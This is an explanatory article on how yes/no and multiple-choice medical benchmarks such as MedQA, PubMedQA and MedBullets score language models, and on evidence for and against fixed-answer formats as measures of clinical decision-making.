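# Yes/no and multiple-choice tests as measures of clinical decision-making by language models

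## How medical benchmarks turn a patient's case into a scored answer

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to test how well a language model (a program that reads and writes text) handles medical problems. In the best-known benchmarks, the model answers yes or no, or picks one letter from a list of four or five options. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Clinicians' decisions rarely take that form, and how well such a score measures a model's ability to make them is disputed. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on four of these benchmarks. They began from the concern that a high score might reflect clinical competence, but it might also reflect the format of the questions or the model's earlier exposure to them.

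### What a clinician does with a case

The National Academies report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. When a patient comes with a problem, the clinician gathers information by taking a history, examining the body, ordering tests and consulting or referring to colleagues, in whatever order suits the case. The clinician forms hypotheses early, usually several at once. Clinicians call the list of conditions that could explain the findings, ordered by likelihood and danger, the differential diagnosis.

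Each new finding can change the list of possible diagnoses. A test result means little until the clinician weighs it against how likely the disease was before the test. The committee mentions a known error in which a clinician mistakes a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for an infection. Throughout, the clinician also has to judge whether there is enough information to stop investigating. Treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain, once the remaining doubt is small enough to make a sensible choice about what to do next. The patient's response to treatment is new evidence, and it may lead the clinician to start the process again.

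A clinician makes a series of decisions in a case, including what to ask, what to test, whether to act now or wait, and when to change their mind. A benchmark designer picks one point in that series, writes down everything known up to then, and asks a question whose answer can be scored.

### The forms an answer can take

An output format is the form in which a model must answer. In an example from the item-writing guide of the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021), a 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker in his arms and legs over four days, shortly after a respiratory infection. His reflexes are gone and his breathing is fast and shallow. The most likely diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The table shows this case in different output formats, ordered roughly from the one that gives the model the least freedom to the one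 that gives it the most.

| Output format | What the model must return | A question about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (a binary item) | One of two permitted answers | Does he have Guillain-Barré syndrome? |
| Yes/no/maybe | One of three, the third for unsettled evidence | Would a spinal tap today confirm it? |
| Single best answer | One letter from a list | Which of these five diagnoses is most likely? |
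| Several correct answers | Every option that applies | Which of these tests does he need? |
| Ordered scale | One level from a ranked list | How urgent is his case, from A to D? |
| Short free text | A few words, with no options shown | What is the most likely diagnosis? |
| Long free text | An explanation or plan in the model's own words | What should happen next, and why? |
| Structured answer | Entries in defined fields | Ranked diagnoses with probabilities, next tests, urgency |

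The first five rows are fixed-answer tests, meaning the designer lists the possible answers in advance. They often include a forced choice, which is an instruction to pick one listed option even when the model would otherwise ask a question, hedge or decline. The ordered scale is the natural format for triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need to be seen. A structured answer is hard to place in this order because its layout is fixed but its contents are open.

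Most yes/no items in current use test facts and seldom involve patients. *MedCite* (2025) used 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question set written by experts. One asks whether medical hydrology is the same as a spa. Many others, according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), concern links between genes and diseases or interactions between proteins. *FrenchMedMCQA* (2023) contains French pharmacy exam questions that may have more than one correct option. NBME also used select-all items but has retired them. Test-takers had to guess how true a statement must be to count as "true", reviewers kept changing the answer key, and writers who wanted to avoid the ambiguity tended to test isolated facts.

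### How examiners write a multiple-choice item

NBME now uses only single-best-answer items. Each has a stem, normally a vignette (a short account of a patient) followed by a lead-in (the question itself). The correct option is called the key, and the three to seven wrong ones are called distractors. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2024) add in *Large language models for generating medical examinations* that a good stem contains all the information needed to answer. The test-taker therefore does not have to decide what to ask the patient, what to examine or which tests to order.

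The vignette follows a set order, from age and sex through history and examination to laboratory results. NBME advises writers not to stay too close to real cases, which often have atypical features that could confuse the candidate. After the lead-in, the writer produces the correct answer and then the distractors, which are harder to write. They must seem plausible to someone who does not know the answer, but they need not be wholly wrong. The distractors for the man with the weak limbs are acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, myasthenia gravis, polio and polymyositis. Experts would consider each of these somewhat likely, but Guillain-Barré the most likely.

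Two further rules matter for language models. Under the "cover-the-options" rule, a candidate who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the stem alone. An item that asks which of five statements about pseudogout is true breaks this rule, and researchers cannot turn it into a free-text question without rewriting it, because it has no answer without the list. The other rule concerns cueing, the help that listed options give a test-taker who could not have produced the answer unaided. The guide lists the usual cues: a correct option that is longer than the rest, a word from the stem that recurs in the correct option, and a lead-in ending in "an" when only one option starts with a vowel.

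Examiners then check each item against real candidates' answers. They look at how many candidates got it right, whether strong candidates did better on it than weak ones, and which wrong options nobody chose. In one example from the guide, only 2% of candidates picked the option marked correct while 76% picked another, so the answer key is almost certainly wrong.

### How the answer becomes a score

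In the simplest scoring method, the model writes a reply, a program finds the letter of the chosen option in it, and the score (accuracy) is the share of replies that match the answer key. The chosen option is a little harder to find when the model reasons at length before answering. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, used two prompts. The first asked the model to think step by step, and the second added "Therefore the answer is" to the reasoning it had produced. In a later round, they drew 100 replies to each question and used the share naming each option to estimate the model's probability for that option.

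A second method compares the probabilities of the answer options, without requiring a written reply. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, distinguish two versions. Cloze scoring tests each option separately as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable. Lettered scoring shows the model the whole list and compares the probabilities of the options' letters.

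Cloze scoring can favor short options because it multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The product for the longer option is 0.1, so the short one wins. If the program instead averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, the short option gets −1.61 and the long one about −0.77, so the long one wins. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, used this common correction for open-weight models, which anyone can run. Closed models did not give access to the probabilities, so the benchmark scored their generated text instead.

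Neither method works on free text, where "chlamydia" and "infection with *C. trachomatis*" are the same answer. Researchers instead use clinicians or, more cheaply, a model judge, which is a second language model that grades the answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5, with one fixed set of grading instructions, to decide whether each free-text answer matched the key. For long answers, the grader uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry points. Judges make mistakes, so free-text scores depend on the grader as well as on the model being tested. In a structured answer, each field can have its own scoring rule. A program can compare the urgency level with the key, record where the correct diagnosis falls in the ranked list, and test the probabilities for calibration, meaning how closely they match how often the predictions turn out to be true.

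### Four benchmarks

MedQA is probably the most widely used medical question set. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and larger sets in simplified and traditional Chinese. The questions come from real and mock exams that are freely available online. To stay within fair-use law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four. A five-option version is also in circulation. The test set, which researchers use to report scores, has 1,273 questions. Of 100 US questions the team sampled from the development set, 98 described a patient.

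One multiple-choice question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and a culture grows nothing. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the correct answer), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

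*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects. The questions come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests. The dataset excludes questions that rely on an image or a table. Its questions average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 for US questions in MedQA, so they have little room to describe a patient. Many ask for a drug, a dose or a side effect. The 6,150 test questions come from AIIMS PG and their answers are not public, so researchers commonly report results on the 4,183 development questions from NEET PG, or on a sample of them.

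The questions in *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) are about research findings, not individual patients. Many medical articles have a question as their title and answer it in the last lines of the abstract. Jin and colleagues removed those lines and asked for a yes, no or maybe based on the rest. One question is whether giving statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces later atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract reports the arrhythmia in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others. The label is "yes", although the article concluded that statins "seem" to reduce it.

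Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 such items, one with the conclusion in view and one without. They discussed any disagreements and dropped items they could not settle. Half of the 1,000 form the test set. The full release also has 61,200 unlabelled questions and 211,300 that a program made from ordinary titles. The labels are 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%. The team also reports macro-F1, which helps because it combines precision and recall for each answer and weights the three answers equally. The always-yes model would get about 24% on that measure. Some later studies, including *SEMA-RAG*, withhold the abstract, so the model has to find its own evidence, which changes the task considerably.

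MedBullets is the smallest and most recent of these benchmarks. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, gathered 308 questions that the study website Medbullets had linked on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The questions imitate Steps 2 and 3 of the USMLE, which test clinical reasoning more than the textbook-heavy Step 1 does. MedQA's test set mixes 679 Step 1 questions with 594 from the later steps. Each MedBullets question has five answer options, a four-option version and a written explanation. None of them appears in MedQA, although MedQA took some of its questions from the same website.

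### Why researchers turned to exams

By 2020 language models scored near the maximum on popular reading tests, in which a supplied passage contains the answer. Harder multiple-choice sets existed, but they covered school-level science. Medical licensing exams offered professional-level questions that boards already used to assess doctors, and the best system tested in the MedQA paper got only 36.7% of the US questions right, where blind guessing gets 25%. Benchmarks built from these exams kept their format. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) notes that multiple choice prevails in examinations and that many datasets derive from established medical exams. A predefined set of answers also lets researchers measure accuracy without clinical experts, as Qiao Jin, the first author of *PubMedQA*, points out on his blog.

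General-purpose models then made the exams famous. Liévin and colleagues began testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series on these questions in 2022, and by December it had scored 60.2% on MedQA, just over the 60% pass mark. ChatGPT had been released weeks earlier, and other groups quickly tested it on USMLE questions. GPT-4 reached 86.1% on MedQA in 2023, and the best models now score near 95%. Researchers still use MedQA to compare models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares 28 model configurations on all 1,273 test questions. The team chose MedQA because every model could receive the same inputs under the same scoring rule, not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

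## The case against fixed answers: options do part of the clinician's work

Doctors were arguing about multiple-choice exams decades before language models took them. When NBME introduced the format in the 1950s, some US state medical boards disliked it so much that they stopped recognizing NBME's exams for licensing, according to *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). Critics of benchmarks now make much the same complaint, that whoever writes the options has already done part of the clinician's work.

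The writer of a multiple-choice question draws up the differential diagnosis, excludes whatever does not belong on it, and decides which facts are enough to answer, all before the candidate sees the question. The writer also guarantees that one of the options is correct, whereas a real clinician's list may not include the patient's disease. The candidate only has to recognize the best option on a short list.

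Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, point out that they teach their students to form a differential diagnosis, which a single-best-answer question cannot test. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* adds that medicine often has no single best answer. *Development and validation of immediate self-feedback very short answer questions* notes that patients do not normally arrive saying "I have one of these five diagnoses."

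### One patient in four formats

In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after six hours of breathlessness, with sharp chest pain when she breathes in. Her pulse is 108, her oxygen level is slightly low at 93%, and her lungs sound normal. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has traveled to the arteries of the lung and can kill. She may also have pneumonia, a collapsed lung, pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), a heart attack or a strained chest muscle. Nobody has yet recorded whether she has a swollen leg, has had a clot before or is pregnant, any of which would change the odds of an embolism.

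A yes/no question such as "Does she have a pulmonary embolism?" already contains the diagnosis, so the model does not have to think of it. A model that considers an embolism 55% likely and one that considers it 95% likely both answer yes. Neither can answer that it is too early to tell, as a careful doctor would.

Suppose the question is "Which diagnosis is most likely: pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, pericarditis or a collapsed lung?" A candidate who never thought of an embolism can still find it by elimination. Normal lung sounds count against pneumonia and a collapsed lung, and pericarditis does not usually lower the oxygen level. The candidate also does not have to rule out a heart attack or a strained muscle, because neither is listed.

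A **free-text** version of the question is "What could be causing this, and what should happen next?" The model has to come up with pulmonary embolism itself. It can also ask about the patient's legs or say which result would change its answer, but the format doesn't require either. "Probably a pulmonary embolism, get a CT scan" can be graded even though it contains no differential diagnosis.

For a structured answer, the model fills in a form. It might put pulmonary embolism at 40%, pneumonia at 20%, a strained muscle at 20% and everything else at 20% (the numbers are illustrative). It lists leg swelling, earlier clots and pregnancy as missing information. Its next steps are a heart tracing (ECG) and a chest X-ray. If a clot then looks unlikely, it orders a D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule clots out. If a clot looks likely, it skips the D-dimer and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries.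 It marks the case as urgent.

| Part of the decision | Yes/no | Four options | Free text | Structured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential | Reduced to one disease, which the writer names | The writer supplies it | The model must produce it, but may stop at one disease | The form requires a ranked list |
| Probability | Hidden | Hidden, apart from which option comes first | Possible, often as a word such as "likely" | A number for each diagnosis |
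| Next test | Absent | Absent, unless another item asks | Present if the question asks or the model volunteers it | The form requires it |
| Conditional plan | Absent | Absent | Possible | Present if the form has a field for it |
| Request for information | Not allowed | Not allowed | Possible | Present if the form has a field for it |
| Seriousness of an error | A missed clot and a false alarm each cost one point | Every wrong letter costs the same | Depends on the rubric | Depends on the scoring rule for each field |

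An examiner could recover some of the missing rows by writing several multiple-choice items about the same woman, one each on the diagnosis, the next test and treatment, but each item would come with its own list of options. The structured form also gives hints, because a field headed "missing information" reminds the model to ask for some, much as an option reminds a student of a disease. If the stem is a tidy summary of everything needed, even a free-text question spares the model the work of gathering that information, because the writer has already done it.

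### What happens to students when the options go

This matters because experiments on students suggest that many who pick the right answer could not have named it without seeing the options.

Newble, Baxter and Elmslie (1979), in *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests*, gave students and doctors identical and equivalent tests in both formats, with content relevant to a hospital intern's work. Scores were higher on the multiple-choice version in every comparison, and the gap was wider for junior and less competent students than for the more competent doctors. Newble's team attributed the difference mainly to cueing.

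In the 2016 study, Sam and colleagues asked 266 medical students 15 questions twice, first requiring a typed answer of one to three words and then offering a list of options. On every question, more students answered correctly with the list. One question described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. A junior doctor on call has to think of testing for ketones without a list, but only 42 students did. Another 165 chose the test once they saw it among the options.

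These students always saw the options second, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the question twice. Sam's group then randomized the order in *Very-short-answer questions* (2018), which used 60 questions. 155 students typed their answers first, and 144 saw the options first. Options still raised scores, but the gap was much smaller for students who saw them first, probably because they had already read a list containing the right answer.

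The group's largest study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), used the fixed order again, with 1,417 volunteers from 20 UK medical schools and 50 questions. Scores were 21 percentage points higher with options. Of the students who got a question wrong in free text, an average of 42.7% then got it right from the list, which the study called the "positive cue rate". Blind guessing among five options would give 20%.

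The cue rate helps explain why weaker candidates gain more. Suppose a student can answer a share *p* of the questions unaided, and the list rescues a share *c* of the rest. If the options never mislead anyone who knew the answer, the multiple-choice score is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With *c* at 0.427, a student who knows 40% of the answers scores 66%, a gain of 26 points, while a student who knows 80% scores 89%, a gain of only 9. Even if both are equally good at exam technique, the weaker student gains more because there are more questions they would get wrong without the options.

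Mee and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, at NBME. They took 100 single-best-answer items from the USMLE, made a copy of each without options, and placed both versions in a real internal medicine exam over 12 months. Each student received two items of each kind at random and never saw the same item both ways. About 176 students answered each free-text version. On the 71 items that the team could score fairly, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without. Random guessing explains little of the gap, because on average only about 1% of students chose the least popular wrong option.

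The other 29 items, which three physicians judged too ambiguous to score without their options, may be the critics' best evidence. The question "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers until a list of five lab tests shows what kind of step the writer meant. Another item, which passed the review, had "No further testing is indicated" as its correct answer. It was fairly hard with the options, which showed students that stopping was a possibility, and very hard without them.

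Mee and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, arguing that the two formats measure much the same ability on somewhat different scales. Free-text items correlated with students' overall exam results about as well as multiple-choice items did (averages of 0.19 and 0.18), and 13 of the 71 items were easier without options. The correlations are low, as expected for single questions, and the overall results came entirely from multiple-choice items. Still, the conclusion is plausible, and it is compatible with the critics' main point because a multiple-choice exam may rank students roughly correctly while overstating what each of them could do without a list of options.

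The pooled evidence is more limited than the individual studies might suggest. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) could combine scores from only three studies, with 1,191 participants in six cohorts, and found no significant difference overall between the two formats. One of the three had found higher scores in free text, which its investigators had marked by hand. Without that study, free-text scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower than multiple-choice scores, but this figure comes from only two studies.

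Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten (2004) held that what a question asks matters more than how the candidate records the answer, and they would have reserved open questions for what multiple choice cannot test. Their view weakens the case against options, but it also shows that these experiments test only a small part of the critics' argument. Mee's team left every stem unchanged, so students without options still got a complete case history that somebody else had taken. The 15-point gap therefore measures only how much the list of options helped, not how much the stem did.

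### From exam scores to real patients

In February 2025, Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer applied the argument to language models in "It's time to bench the medical exam benchmark", published in *NEJM AI*. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases, which call for nuanced decisions. The tests are also too inflexible to evaluate the different jobs hospitals want models to do, such as summarizing a conversation or writing a prescription. And because the exams are based on physicians' knowledge, they neglect what nurses and other staff know.

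Raji told Science News that exams became the standard mainly because they make "an easy dataset to compile". She worries that optimism based on exam scores is now leading people to try these systems on patients. She would start from clinical work, by interviewing clinicians, collecting the questions people really put to a model, recruiting people to try to make it fail, and getting usage data from hospitals. Most of these criticisms would also apply to a free-text exam. Raji also says that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how real doctors perform. The student experiments cannot support a claim that broad, since none of them followed students into practice.

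Raji also co-wrote *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025), which tries to measure the problem. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists check a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, and the paper proposes checking medical benchmarks against hospital records in the same way.

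In a trial run, the team matched MedQA questions to real patients. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic medical center that named the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan section. They then tested models on both the questions and the real cases. All seven models with reported results did worse on the real cases. GPT-4 fell from 71% on MedQA to 28%, and Llama 3 fell from 54% to 48%. PMY MedLlama, a medical model, had the highest MedQA score at 75% but scored 36% on the real cases, below three models it had beaten on MedQA.

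Alaa and colleagues then asked whether getting a MedQA question right predicted getting its matching patients right. They defined

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

which would be close to 1 if the benchmark predicted perfectly. It ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4 to 0.56 for Llama 3. The team concludes that MedQA predicts little, because α was not much higher than each model's overall accuracy on real cases.

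That comparison understates how well the benchmark predicts performance on patients, because the overall accuracy already includes the cases that α counts. A better comparison is between α and accuracy on patients matched to questions the model got wrong, which can be calculated from the published figures if they all cover the same questions. For PMY MedLlama the two numbers are 45% and about 9%, so its exam answers were quite informative about how it would do on the matching patients. For Llama 3 they are 56% and about 39%. For GPT-4 they are 29% and about 26%, almost no difference, but GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which makes its result hard to interpret.

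The team thinks the missing options are a likely reason for the drop. They show that every model's MedQA accuracy falls as the number of options rises, although a longer list also makes a lucky guess less likely. The notes also contained far more medical concepts than the exam, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and two patients on the same drug may have little else in common. The experiment shows that these models did worse on real records, but not how much of the drop came from removing the options.

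Alaa and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that hospitals check public ones against their own records and publish the results, without having to share patient data. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks are a reasonable way to find promising models but do not justify using those models on patients.

### Does evidence about students apply to models?

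A test that lists the possible diagnoses, including the right one, cannot show that a model can form a differential diagnosis itself. This part of the argument does not depend on evidence from students.

The 15 points in Mee's experiment and the 42.7% cue rate in Sam's come from medical students, so they don't show how much answer options help a model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between recall and recognition to models, and model scores do usually fall when the options are removed. But a model may lose points for other reasons, or pick up clues in the options that a student would miss.

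The cue rate could also differ between models, which could change how they rank. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly without options and gets half of the rest right when it sees them, while model B answers 65% correctly without options and gets 30% of the rest right when it sees them. A then scores 80% on the multiple-choice test and B about 76%, although B does better without options. Studies in students found that both formats measure much the same ability, but that does not rule out such a reversal in models.

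Passing an exam also means something different for doctors, because they have spent years around patients by the time they qualify. The exam can therefore stand in for skills it does not test directly. Examiners have refined it over decades by watching how people perform. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it serves the same purpose for a language model.

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues that took 21 models through 29 standard cases in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and at management. They were weakest at early diagnostic reasoning and at producing a differential, and they tended to settle on one disease while several were still possible. This supports the critics, because producing a differential is the step that an option writer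 performs for the model. However, exam scores are still a useful guide to clinical performance. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared benchmark results with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found a rank correlation of 0.59.

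## The case for fixed answers: cheap, repeatable and useful for ranking models

A program can score fixed answers and will give the same reply the same score every time, whereas two people grading a free-text answer may disagree.

Grading answers with a program also costs almost nothing. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, put 16,072 multiple-choice questions about hospital records to GPT-5.4 for about $120, and to two cheaper models for about $40 each. That money paid for the models' answers, and the grading was free. By contrast, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson’s disease tasks*, used only 200 questions but had two specialists rate each of the 1,800 answers, with a third to settle disagreements.

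Tests need many questions because small samples give rough scores. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way on 100 questions, and 1.6 points on MedQA's 1,273. Comparing strong models takes even more questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) estimated that its comparison of six leading models would need about 2,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. If those questions called for free-text answers, the six models would produce 17,400 of them, and having two doctors grade each one would require 34,800 readings.

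A fixed key also lets researchers compare models released years apart. GPT-3.5's MedQA score from 2022 and the scores of today's best models use the same questions and key, though not the same prompts. If another language model had graded the 2022 answers, researchers could repeat the grading only while its maker kept that model available.

### How objective is the key?

These advantages depend on the answer key being right. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, took the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong and looked each one up on the study website it came from. Fourteen of the original questions had a figure that MedQA left out. One of them requires comparing two graphs of pressure and volume in the heart, but the MedQA version includes neither graph.

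In another 12 cases, the website had since rewritten an ambiguous question. One of these describes a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur and asks what her condition is associated with. The keyed answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22, but the MedQA version does not rule out another option, the effects of alcohol in pregnancy. The website now adds that the girl has tetany (muscle spasms, here a sign of low calcium), which points to the missing piece of chromosome 22.

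Altogether, 26 of the 63 errors, or 41%, came from problems with the benchmark. The share is high partly because the team checked only wrong answers, where bad questions tend to be more common. The 26 make up about 2% of the whole test, and dropping them would raise o1's score from 95% to 97%. There may be more bad questions among those o1 got "right", since a model that gives the expected answer about a graph it cannot see has probably guessed well or memorized the question.

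Defenders can fairly reply that every model faces the same faulty questions, so the faults hardly affect a comparison between a model that scores 60% and one that scores 86%. The faults matter much more near the top of the scale, where they account for about two of the last five percentage points.

Answer keys also become outdated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's answers matched the key on 171 of 172 questions from specialty-training exams. The exception was a question from 2011–2012 about preventing hip fractures, which four other models also answered differently from the key, in both Spanish and English. An outdated key seems at least as likely as five models making the same mistake.

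Even with multiple-choice questions, researchers must choose a rule for finding the answer letter in a model's reply. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, scored each dataset twice, once by the first option named in each reply and once by the last, and reported the higher score. Anyone can repeat that procedure, but a different rule could give a different score.

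### A screen for knowledge

Many researchers who use these tests claim only that they are a first test for a model to pass. Ren and colleagues consider exam questions useful for probing basic knowledge but increasingly inadequate for judging how useful a model would be in the clinic. Xie and colleagues similarly say that closed questions test whether a model can supply correct information but are less suited to testing how it explains itself or handles uncertainty.

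On this view, a failing score is informative even though a passing score proves little, because a model that cannot pick the right drug from a list of five is unlikely to think of it unprompted. This seems right as a general rule, although a model can also score low because it leaves questions blank. Ministral-3-14B scored 64% on an older set of 962 questions about hospital records, well below two smaller models from the same family, but Kim and colleagues found that it had left 310 questions blank and answered about 94% of the rest correctly.

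A screening test can also use patient records instead of exam questions. In April 2026, Ren and colleagues introduced MR-Bench, a multiple-choice test with cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. They chose multiple choice because open-ended grading had proved unstable. The same 500 answers scored 0.247 with one model judge and 0.420 with another.

MR-Bench has 1,000 hospital admissions, 250 from each of four periods. It sets two tasks with eight options each, of which several can be correct. In the first, the model gets the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and allergies, and a prescription list with some drugs hidden. It has to pick the missing drugs, and the wrong options include drugs known to interact badly with the right ones. In the second, it has to pick the procedures the patient needed from a list that includes other patients' procedures.

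GPT-5 did best, averaging 64%, with 54% on drugs and 74% on procedures. So a fixed-answer test can be hard and can expose weaknesses that exam questions miss. Critics of medical benchmarks object partly to the exam content, which designers can change while keeping the fixed-answer format.

The team also compared 13 small models that had extra medical training with the general models they were built from. MedQA and MR-Bench results matched on whether the training had helped in 11 of the 13 cases, which is decent support for using MedQA as a screen. One large exception was MedGemma 4B. It scored higher than its base model on MedQA (60% to 46%) but lower on the real records in MR-Bench (27% to 37%).

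MR-Bench has its own weakness, because its answer key records what the hospital's doctors did. A model would lose credit for choosing a different drug, even one that might have suited the patient just as well. Items with several correct options are also the type that NBME retired.

### Same order, lower scores

The best evidence for fixed-answer tests may be that models rank in much the same order with or without options. Kim and colleagues tested this in June 2026. Their benchmark covers 967 patients, each with one to five discharge summaries (the hospital's written account of a stay). The model answers a series of linked questions about each patient, such as what treatment followed a finding and whether it worked. After each of these content questions, an evidence question asks where in the notes the answer is. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and options, and 11 doctors and a nurse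 reviewed them.

The team then took 200 of the patients, with 3,286 question-answer pairs, and had 23 models answer in free text. GPT-5.4 graded each answer 0, 1 or 2. Across the models, multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.948 for content and 0.934 for evidence, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, were 0.879 and 0.890. The team concluded that multiple choice is a practical option for this benchmark.

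These figures are high, but they don't measure how good the models are. All 23 models scored lower on content in the free-text sample than on the full multiple-choice set, by about 21 points on average. The table shows how this can happen, using five invented models that each answer the same 100 questions in both formats.

| Invented model | Right with options | Right in free text | Right both ways | Right only with options | Right only in free text |
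|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 22 | 18 | 32 | 4 |
| B | 65 | 36 | 32 | 33 | 4 |
| C | 88 | 66 | 62 | 26 | 4 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 57 | 33 | 3 |
| E | 92 | 63 | 60 | 32 | 3 |

The correlation between the two score columns is 0.99, even though the average score drops from 77 to 49. Correlation depends on how far each model's score is from the average in each format. Subtracting 20 points from every free-text score would also lower their average by 20, so the correlation would not change.

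It also doesn't reflect what happens on individual questions. Each invented model is right in one format and wrong in the other on 30 to 37 of the 100 questions. So if model E chooses the correct diagnosis from a list, we can't assume it would have named that diagnosis without the list. *ROUNDS* (2026) found that when real models choose the correct diagnosis from a list, they often fail to give it in answer to an open-ended question.

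The 0.99 correlation also depends heavily on models A and B, which are much weaker than the rest. Among C, D and E alone, the correlation is −0.5, and the model that ranks last when given answer options ranks first without them.

A little algebra shows why a wide range of models helps. Suppose a model's score in each format is its general strength plus a quirk that belongs to that format. If strength has variance *V* across the models, and the quirks have variance *N* in each format and are independent of strength and of each other, the expected correlation is

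*r* = *V* / (*V* + *N*).

The models' content scores in EHRNote-ChatQA had a standard deviation of 14 points. If strength varies that much and the quirks have a standard deviation of 4 points, *r* is 196/(196 + 16), or 0.92. For a group of similar models whose strength has a standard deviation of only 3 points, *r* falls to 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, with the same quirks.

The real data follow this pattern. Multiple-choice content scores for the 23 models ranged from 43% to 98%. Among the 13 models that scored 87% or more, the correlation with free-text scores falls to about 0.66, based on the published scores. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 92% and 91% respectively on multiple choice, but 62% and 77% in free text.

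Similarly, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five other AI benchmarks question by question and found that each was least informative about the strongest models in its range. On one benchmark, raw accuracy among models of similar ability correlated at only 0.21 with a broader estimate of capability. On medical questions, removing the answer options lowered models' scores by 31 points on average, and Nananukul and Kejriwal add that multiple choice makes small models look closer in ability to large ones than they are.

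Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to separate weak models from strong ones. It is less useful to a hospital choosing among the three or four best models, because the ranking is least reliable in that narrow range. The EHRNote-ChatQA experiment also used questions about what a patient's notes say, so it did not test whether models would keep their order on questions about what to do next.

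### When every model scores about 97%

Xie and colleagues show that a closed test can reveal little about current models. They wrote 200 new questions on Parkinson's disease, of which 43 were open and 157 were closed (true/false or multiple-choice, with one or more correct options). In July 2026 they tested nine models on these questions, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models scored between 96.2% and 98.7% on the closed questions, with no significant difference among them.

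The specialists also rated the factual accuracy of each full answer, including its explanation, on a five-point scale. The team used Kendall's W to measure how consistently these ratings ranked the models, from 0 (no consistent order across questions) to 1 (the same order on every question). W was 0.020 for closed questions and 0.121 for open ones. For ratings of clinical reasoning across all 200 questions, it was 0.256.

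Open questions did better, but 0.121 is still low and comes from only 43 questions. The accuracy ratings also varied little, with between 74% and 88% of each model's answers getting a 4. Longer answers tended to get higher reasoning ratings, so some of the apparent separation may come from length.

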